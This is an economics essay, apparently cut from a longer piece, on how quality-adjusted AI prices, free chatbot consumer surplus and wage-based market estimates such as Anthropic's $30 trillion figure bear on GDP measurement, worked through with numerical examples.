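The economy grows 28 percent at old prices, from 100 to 127.98, and 4.4 percent at new prices, from 99.09 to 103.43. The first calculation uses the price people paid when there was only one unit of AI for all 27 units, though few would have bought 27 at that price. The second counts the original unit at a small fraction of what its buyer paid.

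BEA uses the Fisher index, which multiplies the two growth factors and takes the square root:

√(1.2798 × 1.0438) = 1.156

Real GDP grows by 15.6 percent. In an ordinary economy, the two measures are so close that averaging them is uncontroversial. Here they are 24 points apart, so the average is only as good as the case for weighting them equally. The choice of formula also matters within the AI sector, where a Fisher index of inference and training would put growth in real AI production at about 18.5 times instead of 23.7.

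To cover more than two years, statisticians calculate a Fisher index for each pair of neighboring years and multiply the results together, a method called chaining. The chained values of the components do not sum to the chained total. The table extends the example by another year with the same changes in prices and quantities.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real AI output, year 1 dollars | 1 | 27 | 729 |
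| Everything else, year 1 dollars | 99 | 101.0 | 103.0 |
| Chained real GDP, year 1 dollars | 100 | 115.6 | 153.5 |
| AI's share of actual spending | 1% | 2.4% | 5.5% |

By year 3, real AI output is almost five times real GDP. A part cannot be larger than the whole, so dividing one chained value by another does not give a share. AI's share of the economy can be calculated only from nominal figures, and in year 3 it is 5.5 percent. For the same reason, the valid comparison for 2025 is between the nominal $251 billion and nominal GDP.

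The nominal figure measures what AI output can buy. The imaginary island where all this computing takes place exports about 39 times as many AI answers as a year earlier, but these exports pay for only about 2.4 times as many goods from the mainland. Korinek and McKelvey compare this to a country whose export prices collapse as its production expands.

### AI that businesses use up

In the two-good economy, AI is a final product. When a business uses AI to make something else, a fall in the price of AI does not raise real GDP in the same way.

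Suppose a software company sells programs for $100 and spends $1 of that on AI. The next year it uses 27 times as much AI, at one eleventh of the price, and sells the same programs for $100. Statisticians deflate a company's output and inputs separately, then subtract the inputs from the output.

| At year 1 prices, $ | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI company's value added | 1 | 27 |
| Software company's output | 100 | 100 |
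| Software company's AI input | 1 | 27 |
| Software company's value added | 99 | 73 |
| Real GDP | 100 | 100 |

Adjusting AI for quality makes the AI company look far more productive and the software company less productive, but it does not change real GDP. Real GDP grows only if customers get more or better programs. A matched-model deflator for software may miss improvements in the programs, and correcting the price of AI will not fix that error in the price of software.

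Some AI output, such as household subscriptions, is final, so a better deflator for it would raise real GDP directly. The size of this portion is unknown.

### An upper bound of 2 and 4 percentage points

Korinek and McKelvey calculate how much higher real GDP growth would have been if all the quality improvement in AI had passed directly into final output. They get an upper bound of 2 percentage points for 2024 and 4 for 2025. Measured growth in 2025 was about 2 percent, so an extra 4 points would roughly triple it.

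A calculation like the one for the two-good economy gives similar results for American AI. Spending on AI computing was about 0.31 percent of GDP in 2024, and real AI production in 2025 was 23.7 times its 2024 level. If all of this production were final output, AI would have added 7.0 percentage points to 2025 growth at 2024 prices and 0.7 points at 2025 prices. The Fisher index, which averages the two, gives an upper bound of 3.8 points for 2025. The Fisher figure for 2024 is 1.7 points.

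It also requires AI's customers to have increased their own output by an unlikely amount. A law firm that spent $1 on AI in 2024 and bought 24 times as much AI the next year would have had to give its clients an additional $23 worth of legal work. A firm that used the better model to draft the same contracts would have added far less.

The 4 points do not limit what AI can add to the economy, however, because the bound values AI at what customers paid for it, and a business can gain much more from a tool than it costs. For example, a $25 code generator might allow a company to sell a second $100 program. Korinek and McKelvey are concerned about future mismeasurement of AI and do not claim that it is large enough today to change headline figures materially.

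### Do better test scores mean more output?

The 94 percent deflator counts models with the same benchmark scores as equally useful, but customers' choices suggest they are not. Demirer and colleagues find that open-source models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar scores, yet account for less than 30 percent of tokens on OpenRouter. Most buyers evidently want something the benchmarks do not measure, such as reliability. An index that follows the cheapest model in each tier may therefore track prices that few customers pay.

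Users may also have little need for the added quality. Conversable Economist argues that more speed and power could be worth less and less beyond some point. If last year's model translated a restaurant menu perfectly, a stronger one cannot improve the translation. In data from Demirer and colleagues, people use models far below the frontier for translation and role-play, though programmers choose models close to it. Even at the 90th percentile, the models in use score well below the best available.

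However, a follow-up study quoted in the newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger* found that the median intelligence score of models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 over 2025. In the original study, the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant even as the price of any given level of performance fell sharply. Customers could have kept last year's quality and saved most of their money, but many bought better models. They must have preferred one better answer to the 16 answers of last year's quality they could have bought for the same price. This doesn't mean the better answer is worth 16 times as much to them as one older answer, because the sixteenth older answer may be worth almost nothing.

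Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain, but argue that growth would be extraordinary even if they had overstated the improvement somewhat. This holds for moderate errors. But if prices had fallen by a factor of 1.6 instead of 16, real inference output would have grown about fourfold, which is still fast, instead of 39-fold. Their index may also understate the gains, because it adds a new performance tier only the month after the tier appears and misses the benefit of tasks that no earlier model could do.

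Zhu's hedonic index values a gain in capability at the extra price charged for more capable models, without assuming how much a higher score is worth. It combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. A matched-model index fell by only 7 percent a year, because new models were released at prices close to those of the weaker models they replaced.

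The hedonic result depends on which benchmarks go into the scale. Six of them showed signs that models might have seen the questions during training. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models but reduced the estimated yearly fall in price from 40 to 29 percent, because a price index depends on how much better one model is than another, not just on their order.

Other researchers measure the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score, counting all the tokens a model uses. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that this cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. In its most detailed test, on graduate-level science questions, the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest scores and 1.7 for the lowest. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates a factor of 13 a year since 2023 across five benchmarks. Epoch AI's earlier estimates ranged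 from 9 to 900 a year, but they track the price per token and don't account for longer answers.

The next table applies several of these deflators to the two-good economy. Spending is the same in every row, with spending on AI rising from 1 to 2.45. AI is again a final product.

| Deflator | Yearly fall in AI's price | Growth in real AI output | Growth in real GDP (Fisher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | 7% | 2.6 times | 3.6% |
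| Zhu, hedonic | 40% | 4.1 times | 4.5% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, low | 80% | 12 times | 8.7% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, high | 90% | 25 times | 14.5% |
| Roodman | 92% | 32 times | 17.8% |
| Korinek and McKelvey, inference | 94% | 39 times | 21.0% |

The rows cover different periods, and Zhu's are per token while the others allow for longer answers. They also measure different things. The cost of reaching last year's best score matters to customers who still want that level of performance. A GDP deflator has to cover everything customers buy, including the newest models, which have become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. The hedonic approach is closer to how a statistical agency would convert total AI revenue into real output, although Zhu's index gives every listing equal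 weight regardless of sales.

### Margins and prices in 2026

Korinek and McKelvey estimate spending from the value of computing but take their deflator from the price of the finished service. This works only if AI companies' margin over computing costs stays about the same. If companies halved their markup over those costs during the year, a 16-fold fall in price would reflect only an eightfold fall in cost, and output would have grown about 19-fold rather than 39-fold.

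The paper defends its assumption of stable margins by noting that AI companies earn positive but modest gross margins on inference, which is consistent with that assumption. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether margins had changed by comparing closed models with open ones, whose prices should stay near cost because any company can offer them. Prices of closed models fell somewhat faster, so shrinking margins probably explain part of the decline. Better algorithms explain more of it, reducing costs about threefold a year.

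Price changes in 2026 make it harder to assume that margins are stable. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices fell during the year while rental prices for AI chips rose. When this happens, either each chip is producing many more tokens or someone's margin is shrinking.

It is less clear how far prices fell at constant quality. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) cites data from Ramp, an expense management company, showing that the effective price firms paid per token fell 41 percent between March and September. Public token price indexes also fell sharply, according to *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026). But Zhu's hedonic index did not fall from January to July.

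These findings can all be correct. The average price a firm pays drops when it switches to a weaker model or negotiates a discount, and neither affects list prices at constant capability. Much of the drop may also have come after July. The 94 percent yearly fall describes 2023 to 2025, and the 2026 data don't support extending it.

### The semiconductor precedent

Semiconductors show how a badly measured price can distort GDP. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) studied Intel's desktop processors. From 2009 to 2013, their preferred hedonic index fell 42 percent a year, while the official producer price index for processors fell 6 percent.

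The cause was a change in how Intel set its list prices. In the early 2000s Intel cut the price of every chip within a year of its introduction, so a matched-model index captured the effect of newer, better chips. Intel made such cuts for only about 20 percent of later chips. Matched-model prices therefore fell slowly, even though each new generation offered much more performance for the money. Zhu finds the same pattern in AI, where improvement comes from new models while older models keep their prices.

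The quality measure mattered. When Byrne and colleagues used technical features such as clock speed instead of performance on standard tasks, their hedonic price index also fell much more slowly. Clock speeds had stopped rising because of overheating, but Intel was improving its chips in other ways.

Over the four years, prices fell 22 percent according to the official index and 89 percent according to the hedonic index. For the same sales, real output at the end would be almost seven times as large under the hedonic index as under the official one. Yet Byrne and colleagues conclude that adopting the hedonic index would change real GDP growth little, because most chips are intermediate inputs and GDP directly includes only chip exports minus imports. Better chips still raised GDP through the computers that contained them, which statisticians adjusted for quality separately.

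AI could repeat this pattern, with huge growth in real output and a modest share of GDP. Korinek and McKelvey think it may not, because chips made people more productive and the gains depended on how much people could do with them. AI may instead replace human labor, in which case better AI could raise final output without that limit. National accountants could detect this increase without a quality-adjusted AI index, as long as they could measure the additional legal advice, software or medical care that people received. AI prices might also stop falling so quickly once customers compared them with wages instead of last year's models. Revenue would then grow nearly as fast as real output, and AI's nominal share of GDP would rise with it.

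## Free services and benefits that GDP leaves out

Even a perfect price index would miss the AI that people use for free, because a deflator can only adjust spending for changes in price and quality, and free use involves no spending. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) examined card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that only about 2.9 percent paid for a major AI service in April 2026.

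Economists measure what users gain as consumer surplus, the difference between the most they would pay for something and what they do pay. Someone who would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot but gets it free has a surplus of $50 a month.

### A chatbot worth $50 a month

Suppose the AI lab spends $5 a month on rented computing to serve this person. If investors cover the cost, the lab earns no revenue from the service, and the computing counts as an intermediate input. The cloud company's value added rises by $5 and the lab's falls by $5, so GDP stays the same.

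Now suppose a shoe company pays the lab $8 a month to show the person advertisements. The lab gains $8 in revenue, but the shoe company's value added falls by $8 because the advertisements are one of its inputs. GDP rises only if the shoe company raises its prices or sells more. The $8 is also a poor measure of the $50, because advertisers pay for the number of viewers, not for how much each one enjoys or learns.

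If the lab charges $20 instead, GDP rises by $20 and the surplus falls to $30, although the service is the same. The free chatbot might also lead the person to cancel a $15 translation app, which lowers GDP by $15 until the person spends the money on something else.

| $ per month | Lab's revenue | Lab's value added | Change in GDP | Consumer surplus from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, funded by investors | 0 | −5 | 0 | 50 |
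| Free, funded by advertising | 8 | 3 | 0 | 50 |
| $20 subscription | 20 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| Free, replaces a $15 app | 0 | −5 | −15 | 50 |

The last case resembles an example in *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023). Consumers who used to buy a phone and a camera now buy only a smartphone, at the old price of the phone. Measured GDP falls by the price of the camera, and consumer surplus rises by the same amount.

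Surplus is also different from a mismeasured price. A quality-adjusted price index can count a better $20 subscription as more real output, but it leaves out the improvement in free versions, which Furman describes in Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026). An analyst who adjusts the price for quality and then adds the whole increase in subscribers' surplus would count part of the subscription's improvement twice.

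### How GDP-B values a free service

Brynjolfsson and his coauthors call their extended measure GDP-B (B for "benefits"). Since a free service has no price, they run experiments to find the smallest payment people would accept to give it up for a month. In *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen treats this payment as equal to consumer surplus for both free and paid services, because someone who gives up a paid service also saves its price.

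The simpler of their two methods adds these payments to GDP:

Total income = nominal GDP + yearly payment required per user × number of users

Dividing the growth of total income by the growth of prices then gives real growth in GDP-B.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main example is Facebook. In 2016 and 2017, they offered each of 2,885 American users a single amount between $1 and $1,000 to stop using it for a month. To give everyone a reason to answer honestly, they carried out the choice of one participant in every 200 and checked remotely that those who took the money stayed off the site. The median user required $42.17 a month, or about $506 a year. Multiplied by 202 million users, that is $102 billion, which raises total income in 2017 from $19.39 trillion to $19.49 trillion.

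Facebook did not exist in 2003, so the whole $102 billion counts as growth. GDP-B grew 29.5 percent between 2003 and 2017, compared with 28.8 percent for real GDP, a difference of about 0.05 percentage points a year. The second method, which also estimates the price at which nobody would use Facebook, gives a difference of 0.11 points a year.

### The estimates for generative AI

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to chatbots. They recruited adult users of generative AI through Prolific, an online survey platform, and asked whether they would give up "all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for one month, starting the next morning. Each person saw one randomly chosen offer of $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500. The researchers used the share who refused each amount to estimate a demand curve. The area under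 the curve up to $500 is the average payment users required to give up the tools for a month.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Average payment required per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median payment required per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American users, millions | 98.8 | 115.3 |
| Consumer surplus per year, $ billion | 116.2 | 172.3 |

Of the $56 billion increase, about $31 billion came from higher valuations among the original number of users, $19 billion from new users at the original valuation, and $5 billion from the combined effect of more users and higher valuations.

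The newest estimate, from a third survey of 2,000 people, is $183 billion for July 2026, or 0.55 percent of US GDP. Nguyen reports that individual valuations fell slightly after March, so the latest increase came from growth in the number of users. The estimate rose by $67 billion over the year, or 0.2 percent of GDP, so including chatbots would have raised growth by about 0.2 percentage points, more than Facebook added in an average year by either method.

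### A few users account for most of the total

The average payment is more than ten times the median. The researchers used the median for Facebook, to keep extreme answers from distorting the result, but used the average for AI. An average is the right basis for a total, but this one depends heavily on the few people who place a very high value on AI and on the cutoff used in the calculation. The published average and median are enough to reconstruct the demand curve for March 2026 and recalculate the total with other cutoffs.

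| Method | Payment per user per month | Total per year, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Average, valuations capped at $200 | about $65 | about 90 |
| Average, capped at $500 (as published) | $124.50 | 172 |
| Average, capped at $1,000 | about $200 | about 280 |
| Median | $11.48 | 16 |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the $500 limit conservative because 12 percent of respondents refused even that offer. Some of them surely value AI at more than $500 a month, but others may have refused because the payment was hypothetical.

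The offers were hypothetical, unlike those in the Facebook experiment. People may misjudge how they would behave, or refuse to sell something on principle because they give up no real money by refusing. The researchers acknowledge this but reply that any bias is probably similar in each survey, which makes the change over time more reliable than the level. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help anyone compare the level with GDP.

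The respondents may also use AI more than most people do. About a quarter said they had a paid subscription, including subscriptions paid for by employers. If the same share of all users had one, that would be roughly 14 percent of working-age adults, far above the 2.9 percent in the card data. Employers' payments and smaller providers explain some of the difference. But frequent use is the strongest predictor of a high valuation, so if the survey attracted heavy users, multiplying their average valuation by 115 million people overstates the total.

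The low number of paying customers does not by itself contradict the survey, because a subscription buys only the improvement over the free version, while respondents were asked about losing both the free and paid versions.

Adding the surplus to GDP can also count some benefits twice. Nearly half of the respondents use AI for work, and they ask for more money to give it up than other respondents do. If a freelance designer refuses $200 to give up the tool because it helps her finish more paid projects, GDP already includes that benefit through her sales. Work use also affects the comparison between $172 billion of surplus in the United States and $14.2 billion of worldwide consumer revenue in 2025, because the surplus includes use at work but the revenue excludes sales to businesses.

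### Services that replace each other

Adding up valuations of individual services can also understate their combined value. Someone who loses ChatGPT can switch to Gemini, so they might accept $5 to give up either one but require $50 to give up both. Asking about each separately would give a total of $10. The University of Cambridge's *How Should We Measure the Digital Economy?* describes this pattern in earlier experiments, where people required more money to give up a whole category of digital goods than the sum of what they required for each application in it.

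The AI surveys avoid this problem by asking about all AI tools at once, but it returns when an analyst adds the value of chatbots to that of other products. Search engines can partly replace chatbots, so adding separate valuations for the two gives too low a total. Adding separate valuations for chatbots and smartphones gives too high a total, because the payment people require to give up their phone already covers losing the chatbot on it.

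### Surplus from everything else

People get consumer surplus from coffee, electricity and running water as well as from chatbots. The blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025) observes that the GDP-B approach could therefore extend to every good or service. Adding only AI's surplus to GDP values AI at what it is worth to users, but tap water at the price they pay. The 0.55 percent is a useful indication of size, but it is not AI's share of the economy, and ranking AI against other industries this way would be meaningless.

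Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they want to measure how welfare changes when new goods appear, and that they cannot correct past omissions such as the arrival of radio and television. This is a good answer for growth over a few years, as long as the surplus from older goods stays about the same. It works less well over longer periods, because comparing GDP-B growth in the 2020s with ordinary GDP growth in the 1950s would include the benefits of chatbots but leave out those of television.

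Proponents of GDP-B agree with the objection that GDP was never meant to measure welfare, and conclude that a second measure is needed. GDP-B is best understood as that second measure. It can show that people benefit from AI more than they spend on it, but a large surplus does not mean that a government could tax it or that a lab could collect it as revenue.

### Did free services hide productivity growth?

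Economists had a similar argument about the internet. Between 1995 and 2004, output per hour worked in the United States grew by 2.8 percent a year. From 2005 to 2015, it grew by only 1.3 percent a year, while smartphones and social networks were spreading. Some economists suspected that the faster growth had continued but the statistics did not capture it.

In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, Syverson (2016) calculated how much output the statistics would have to be missing to explain the slowdown. Without the slowdown, GDP in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher, or about $8,400 per person. Consumers surely enjoyed a large surplus in 2015, but they also did in 2004, so the amount to compare with the $2.7 trillion is the increase in unmeasured surplus between those years.

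Most published estimates of the surplus from internet access came to less than $150 billion when Syverson updated them to 2015. The largest estimate was based on the time people spend online. The calculation assumed that every adult and child had 10.8 hours of leisure a day, worth the average after-tax wage of $21.90 an hour, and that the surplus from the internet was 3 percent of the combined value of income and leisure. Even with these generous assumptions, the surplus grew by $842 billion from 2004 to 2015, less than a third of the missing output.

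Two other comparisons supported the same conclusion. Productivity growth slowed in 29 of 30 countries with suitable data, but the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how many households had broadband or how large the country's digital industries were. For US digital industries to account for the missing $2.7 trillion, their real value added would have had to grow almost fivefold between 2004 and 2015, but official figures show growth of 64 percent.

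Syverson also checked whether national income had grown faster than GDP, as it might if companies paid workers to make products they then gave away. Income was higher than GDP, but the gap opened in 1998, before the slowdown, and reflected unusually high profits rather than wages.

Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) reached the same conclusion in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* They corrected the prices of computers and related products and found that the slowdown became slightly worse, because the errors had understated growth by more before 2004, when the United States made more of this equipment itself. They treated the benefits of Facebook and internet searches as a gain in what people can do with their free time. Such gains are real, but they don't show that businesses became more productive, and they were too small to offset the slowdown.

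By the same standard, the surplus from AI is still modest. The $183 billion is about 7 percent of the missing output Syverson tried to account for, and adjusting for inflation would make that share smaller.

### Why AI could be different

Korinek and McKelvey accept these findings but doubt that they will hold for AI, again because it may replace labor. Free digital services require people's time and attention, so their use is limited by the hours in a day. The largest estimate of the internet's value was based on this limited supply of leisure. AI that does a job on its own doesn't have this limit, so the value left out of GDP could be much larger.

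GDP does leave out free services and benefits, but it still counts whatever businesses sell using AI in place of staff. In the most extreme scenario modeled in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year. A change that large would be visible in GDP even if the statistics missed a good part of it.

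The danger is greater where free AI replaces services that people used to buy. Suppose 10 million households stop paying a tax preparer $300 and use a free chatbot instead. Consumption falls by $3 billion, although the households still file their tax returns. If they spend the money on other things and the preparers find other work, GDP recovers. The economy then produces more than before, but the statistics may miss the gain unless they treat the free returns as a fall in the price of tax preparation. Official price indexes have been slow to capture such changes before. Korinek and McKelvey cite a study by the economist Jerry Hausman, which found that leaving out cell phones had overstated inflation in telephone services by about 2.3 percentage points a year.

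AI may also replace unpaid work at home, which GDP has never included. The United States has a satellite account for household production, but Brookings, citing Coyle, warns that such accounts value housework by the hours people spend on it. If a chatbot cut an hour of family paperwork to ten minutes, the account would show less output.

How much GDP misses will depend partly on what AI companies can charge. Egan and colleagues find that consumers increasingly see the major services as close substitutes and switch between them easily. Only 20 to 45 percent of customers are still subscribed after a year. They expect this competition to keep prices down and leave users with a large share of the benefits, unless one company's models become much better than the rest.

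## Valuing AI output at the wages of the work it could replace

Another way to value AI is to price its work at the wages people earn for doing the same thing. This method produces very large numbers, including the total addressable market of more than $30 trillion that Anthropic was preparing to show investors in August 2026. Discussions of such numbers often mix up five amounts:

- the wages employers pay for tasks that AI could do
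- the wages they used to pay for tasks that AI now does
- the cost they save by using AI
- the AI seller's revenue
- the change in GDP

### A $100 task done for $5

Suppose a household pays an agency $100 to translate a box of old family letters. The agency has no other costs and pays the whole $100 to a translator. An AI model could produce an equally good translation for $5.

The wages for work that AI could do are $100, even if the agency never tries the model. If the agency switches, the wages for work that AI does are also $100, the agency saves $95, and the AI seller earns $5. Potential use exceeds actual use when some employers haven't switched. The last column of the table is for a case where the country has 100 such jobs and agencies use AI for 20 of them.

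| $ | One job, done by AI | 100 jobs, 20 done by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages for work AI could do | 100 | 10,000 |
| Wages for work AI does | 100 | 2,000 |
| Cost saved | 95 | 1,900 |
| AI seller's revenue | 5 | 100 |

A headline about a $10,000 market would be describing a business with sales of $100.

If a person has to check the translation at a cost of $20, the saving falls from $95 to $75. Employment law could reduce it further. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at NYU Stern, predicts in his August 2026 slides *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* that some countries will make employers keep paying displaced workers for extended periods. An agency under such a rule would pay $105 for the translation and save nothing until its payments to the translator ended.

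### The effect on GDP

The change in GDP depends on what the translator does next and how many translations customers buy. The table uses real GDP and assumes the AI runs on new computers, so running it doesn't reduce other production.

| After the agency switches to AI | Change in real GDP, $ | AI seller's revenue, $ |
|---|---|---|
| Translator stays idle | 0 | 5 |
| Translator produces $60 of something else | 60 | 5 |
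| Translator produces $100 of something else | 100 | 5 |
| Translator stays idle, customers buy three translations | about 105 | 15 |
| Translator produces $100 of something else, customers buy three translations | about 205 | 15 |

If the translator stays idle, the economy still produces one translation, and only who receives the income changes. An agency that keeps charging $100 gains $95 in profit. If competition lowers its price to $5, the household saves the $95 instead, and nominal GDP falls by that amount unless the household spends the money on something else.

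If the translator finds equally productive work, the economy gets both the translation and $100 of something new. If the AI had used computers that would otherwise have produced $5 of output, every result in the table's first three rows would be $5 lower. GDP would then rise by $95 in the third row, which equals the cost saved. This is why economists estimate AI's effect on productivity from cost savings instead of from the wages of the work AI could replace.

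In the last two rows, the price falls to $5 and customers order three translations instead of one. The two extra translations are worth $200 at the old price and $10 at the new one. For a product that makes up a small part of the economy, BEA's Fisher index comes close to the average of those two values, $105. Spending on translation nevertheless falls from $100 to $15.

Extra demand can also keep the translator employed. If each AI translation sells for $25 and $20 of that pays the translator to check it, five orders earn the translator $100, as much as one translation by hand did.

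### How Anthropic arrived at $30 trillion

Companies usually estimate a total addressable market from what customers already spend on a type of product, such as business software. Anthropic instead considered all the work that AI models could complete, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*. The Journal's sources didn't break down the $30 trillion figure by occupation or country, and Anthropic had not published it at that point.

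The interpretation of the $30 trillion as wages comes from an outside investor, Alex Brunicki of Backed VC. He says in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* (Nolan, 2026) that the market for products like Claude is "essentially the labor market for that work output". If he is right, the $30 trillion is the wages for all the work AI could do, like the $10,000 in the translation example.

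The market would be far smaller if it were measured by software sales. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the company under industry code 7372, which covers prepackaged software. The 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500 stock index, which sell much more than software, had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion in 2025, less than a twelfth of the market Anthropic described.

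Other companies have defined their markets just as broadly. Uber claimed a $6 trillion market in 2019 by including the mileage of every private car. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, claimed a $28.5 trillion market in May 2026, of which $26.5 trillion was AI. Much of the AI portion is presumably work that Anthropic also counted, so adding the two companies' markets would count it twice.

### Which denominator fits a global market

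The table uses the August figure for US GDP in Gizmodo's *Anthropic to Tell Investors It Has Potential Revenue* and world GDP from Nolan. It also includes workers' pay, which is assumed to be roughly half of GDP.

| Denominator | $ trillion | $30 trillion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| US GDP | 32.4 | 93% |
| US pay | about 16 | about 185% |
| World GDP | 120 | 25% |
| Global pay | about 60 | about 50% |

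Comparing the $30 trillion figure with US GDP only indicates its scale. Anthropic sells its services worldwide, and American workers earn little more than half of $30 trillion, so AI cannot replace that much American work. If the figure consists of wages, global pay is the best denominator, though world GDP is also consistent because pay is part of value added. If the figure instead represents what AI companies would charge, it should be compared with world gross output, which is considerably larger.

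Global pay includes the earnings of farmers, builders and nurses. To replace work that accounts for half of it, AI would probably have to be able to do most of the world's office work and a good deal of physical work too.

A global total also hides large differences in wages. If a translator in a poorer country charges $10 for the letters, the same $5 model saves $5 instead of $95. Much of the market's value is therefore in rich countries, although most workers live elsewhere.

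Estimates based on wages can also be too low. EconoTimes' *Arnold Kling Questions TAM Calculations for AI's Economic Effects* (2026) reports the economist's argument that calculations based on current industries leave out industries that AI could make possible. Kling gives the example of American households, whose spending on servants to carry water and wash clothes in 1900 would have been a poor guide to later spending on plumbing and appliances. He does not give his own estimate for AI.

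### The 2028 revenue forecast

Reuters reported that Anthropic projects revenue of roughly $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. That is 0.63 to 0.67 percent of the $30 trillion, and about 0.16 percent of current world GDP.

The forecast of $200 billion in revenue is compatible with very different amounts of automation, depending on how much customers pay relative to the wages of the work replaced. If they paid 5 percent of the former wage, as in the translation example, the revenue would correspond to $4 trillion of work, or 13 percent of the claimed market. At half the wage, it would correspond to $400 billion of work, or 1.3 percent.

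According to the NYU Stern slides, Anthropic would need revenue of close to $1.2 trillion a year to justify a valuation of $2 trillion if the AI market takes ten years to mature. The calculation assumes an after-tax operating margin of 30 percent and a required return of 10 percent. At the offering valuation of $1.5 trillion, the required revenue is about $900 billion a year, which is only 3 percent of the $30 trillion but more than four times the 2028 forecast.

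### GDPval

A wage-based estimate needs evidence about which tasks AI can do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. The tasks are based on work done by professionals with an average of 14 years of experience and cover most of the work activities that the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists for those occupations.

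The benchmark compares the quality of models' finished work with that of industry experts' work. As of October 2025, the best models had been improving roughly linearly and were approaching the experts' quality. Models did better when they reasoned for longer or were given more context about the task or more supporting software and instructions. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so these results understate what current models can do.

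Patwardhan and colleagues also analyzed whether models supervised by people could do the tasks more cheaply and quickly than experts working alone. The saving depends on how often the model succeeds. Suppose an employer tries AI first, has a person check the result, and pays an expert to start again if it isn't good enough:

Expected cost = AI price + cost of checking + failure rate × cost of the expert

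With $5 of AI, $20 of checking and an expert who costs $100, the results are as follows.

| Success rate | Expected cost, $ | Saving, $ | Spending on people, $ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| 50% | 75 | 25 | 70 |
| 80% | 45 | 55 | 40 |
| 95% | 30 | 70 | 25 |

At a success rate of 80 percent, the employer spends 60 percent less on people. The employer breaks even at a success rate of 25 percent, so a model can be worth using long before it matches an expert. These figures assume that the checker notices every failure. An error that reaches a customer could cost much more than $100.

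### From a success rate to a share of GDP

Suppose a model matches experts on 80 percent of the tasks in a test, and the tested sectors produce 75 percent of GDP. Multiplying the two gives 60 percent, which overstates the share of GDP that AI can automate. The table shows how much smaller the share becomes after a few more steps. All of its percentages are invented for illustration.

| Step | Assumption | Remaining share of GDP |
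|---|---|---|
| Value added of the tested sectors | 75% of GDP | 75% |
| Pay | Half of value added | 37.5% |
| Tested occupations | A fifth of that pay | 7.5% |
| Tasks like those in the test | 60% of paid time | 4.5% |
| Tasks the model does well | 80% of those tasks | 3.6% |
| Tasks for which employers use it | A quarter of those | 0.9% |

The half of value added that is not pay is largely income from buildings, equipment and other assets. In real estate, most of the value added is rent. A model that writes flawless leases replaces some of the agents' and lawyers' work, but it doesn't replace the apartments that generate the rent.

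The share of work activities a test covers can also differ from the share of working time it covers, because an activity that takes ten minutes a week counts as much in a list as one that takes three days. Giving a model more context improved its performance in GDPval, but in an ordinary job someone has to gather that context, often by talking to colleagues and clients.

The true figure could be higher than 3.6 percent, because AI may also be able to do work in occupations nobody tested. The 0.9 percent represents wages for the tasks AI does. If AI cost 5 percent of those wages, AI sellers' revenue would be 0.045 percent of GDP.

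### The case for and against using wages

A clear advantage of using wages to measure value is that buyers actually pay them. The household in the example paid $100 for a translation, whereas the people in the chatbot surveys responded to hypothetical offers. Statisticians similarly value unpaid housework at the wages of someone hired to do it. Wages may also be a fair guide to the price of the first tasks AI takes over, when computing power is too scarce to replace many workers and buyers compete for it.

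But the wage is the price of work that only people can do, and buyers purchase limited amounts at that price. A clerk who earns $30 an hour and takes a minute to multiply two large numbers is paid 50 cents per answer. A phone can do at least a billion multiplications a second, which would be worth $500 million at the clerk's rate. By this measure, the phone would produce more than the world's annual GDP in under three days. Nobody would have bought that many answers from clerks, and competition has made multiplication almost free.

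AI sellers face the same pressure. Suppose the translation requires $4 of computing. An AI company can't charge less than that for long, and it can't charge more than $100 while translators offer the same quality. The table applies three prices in this range to the $30 trillion.

| Price of the translation, $ | Seller's margin over computing, $ | Agency's saving, $ | Revenue if AI did all $30 trillion of work |
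|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 95 | $1.5 trillion |
| 30 | 26 | 70 | $9 trillion |
| 90 | 86 | 10 | $27 trillion |

AI does the same work in every row, and real GDP is the same if customers buy the same number of translations and the translator finds the same new job. But AI revenue is 18 times as high in the last row as in the first. The agency may not keep its saving for long, because its competitors can buy the same AI and lower their prices.

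### What would let sellers keep more of the value

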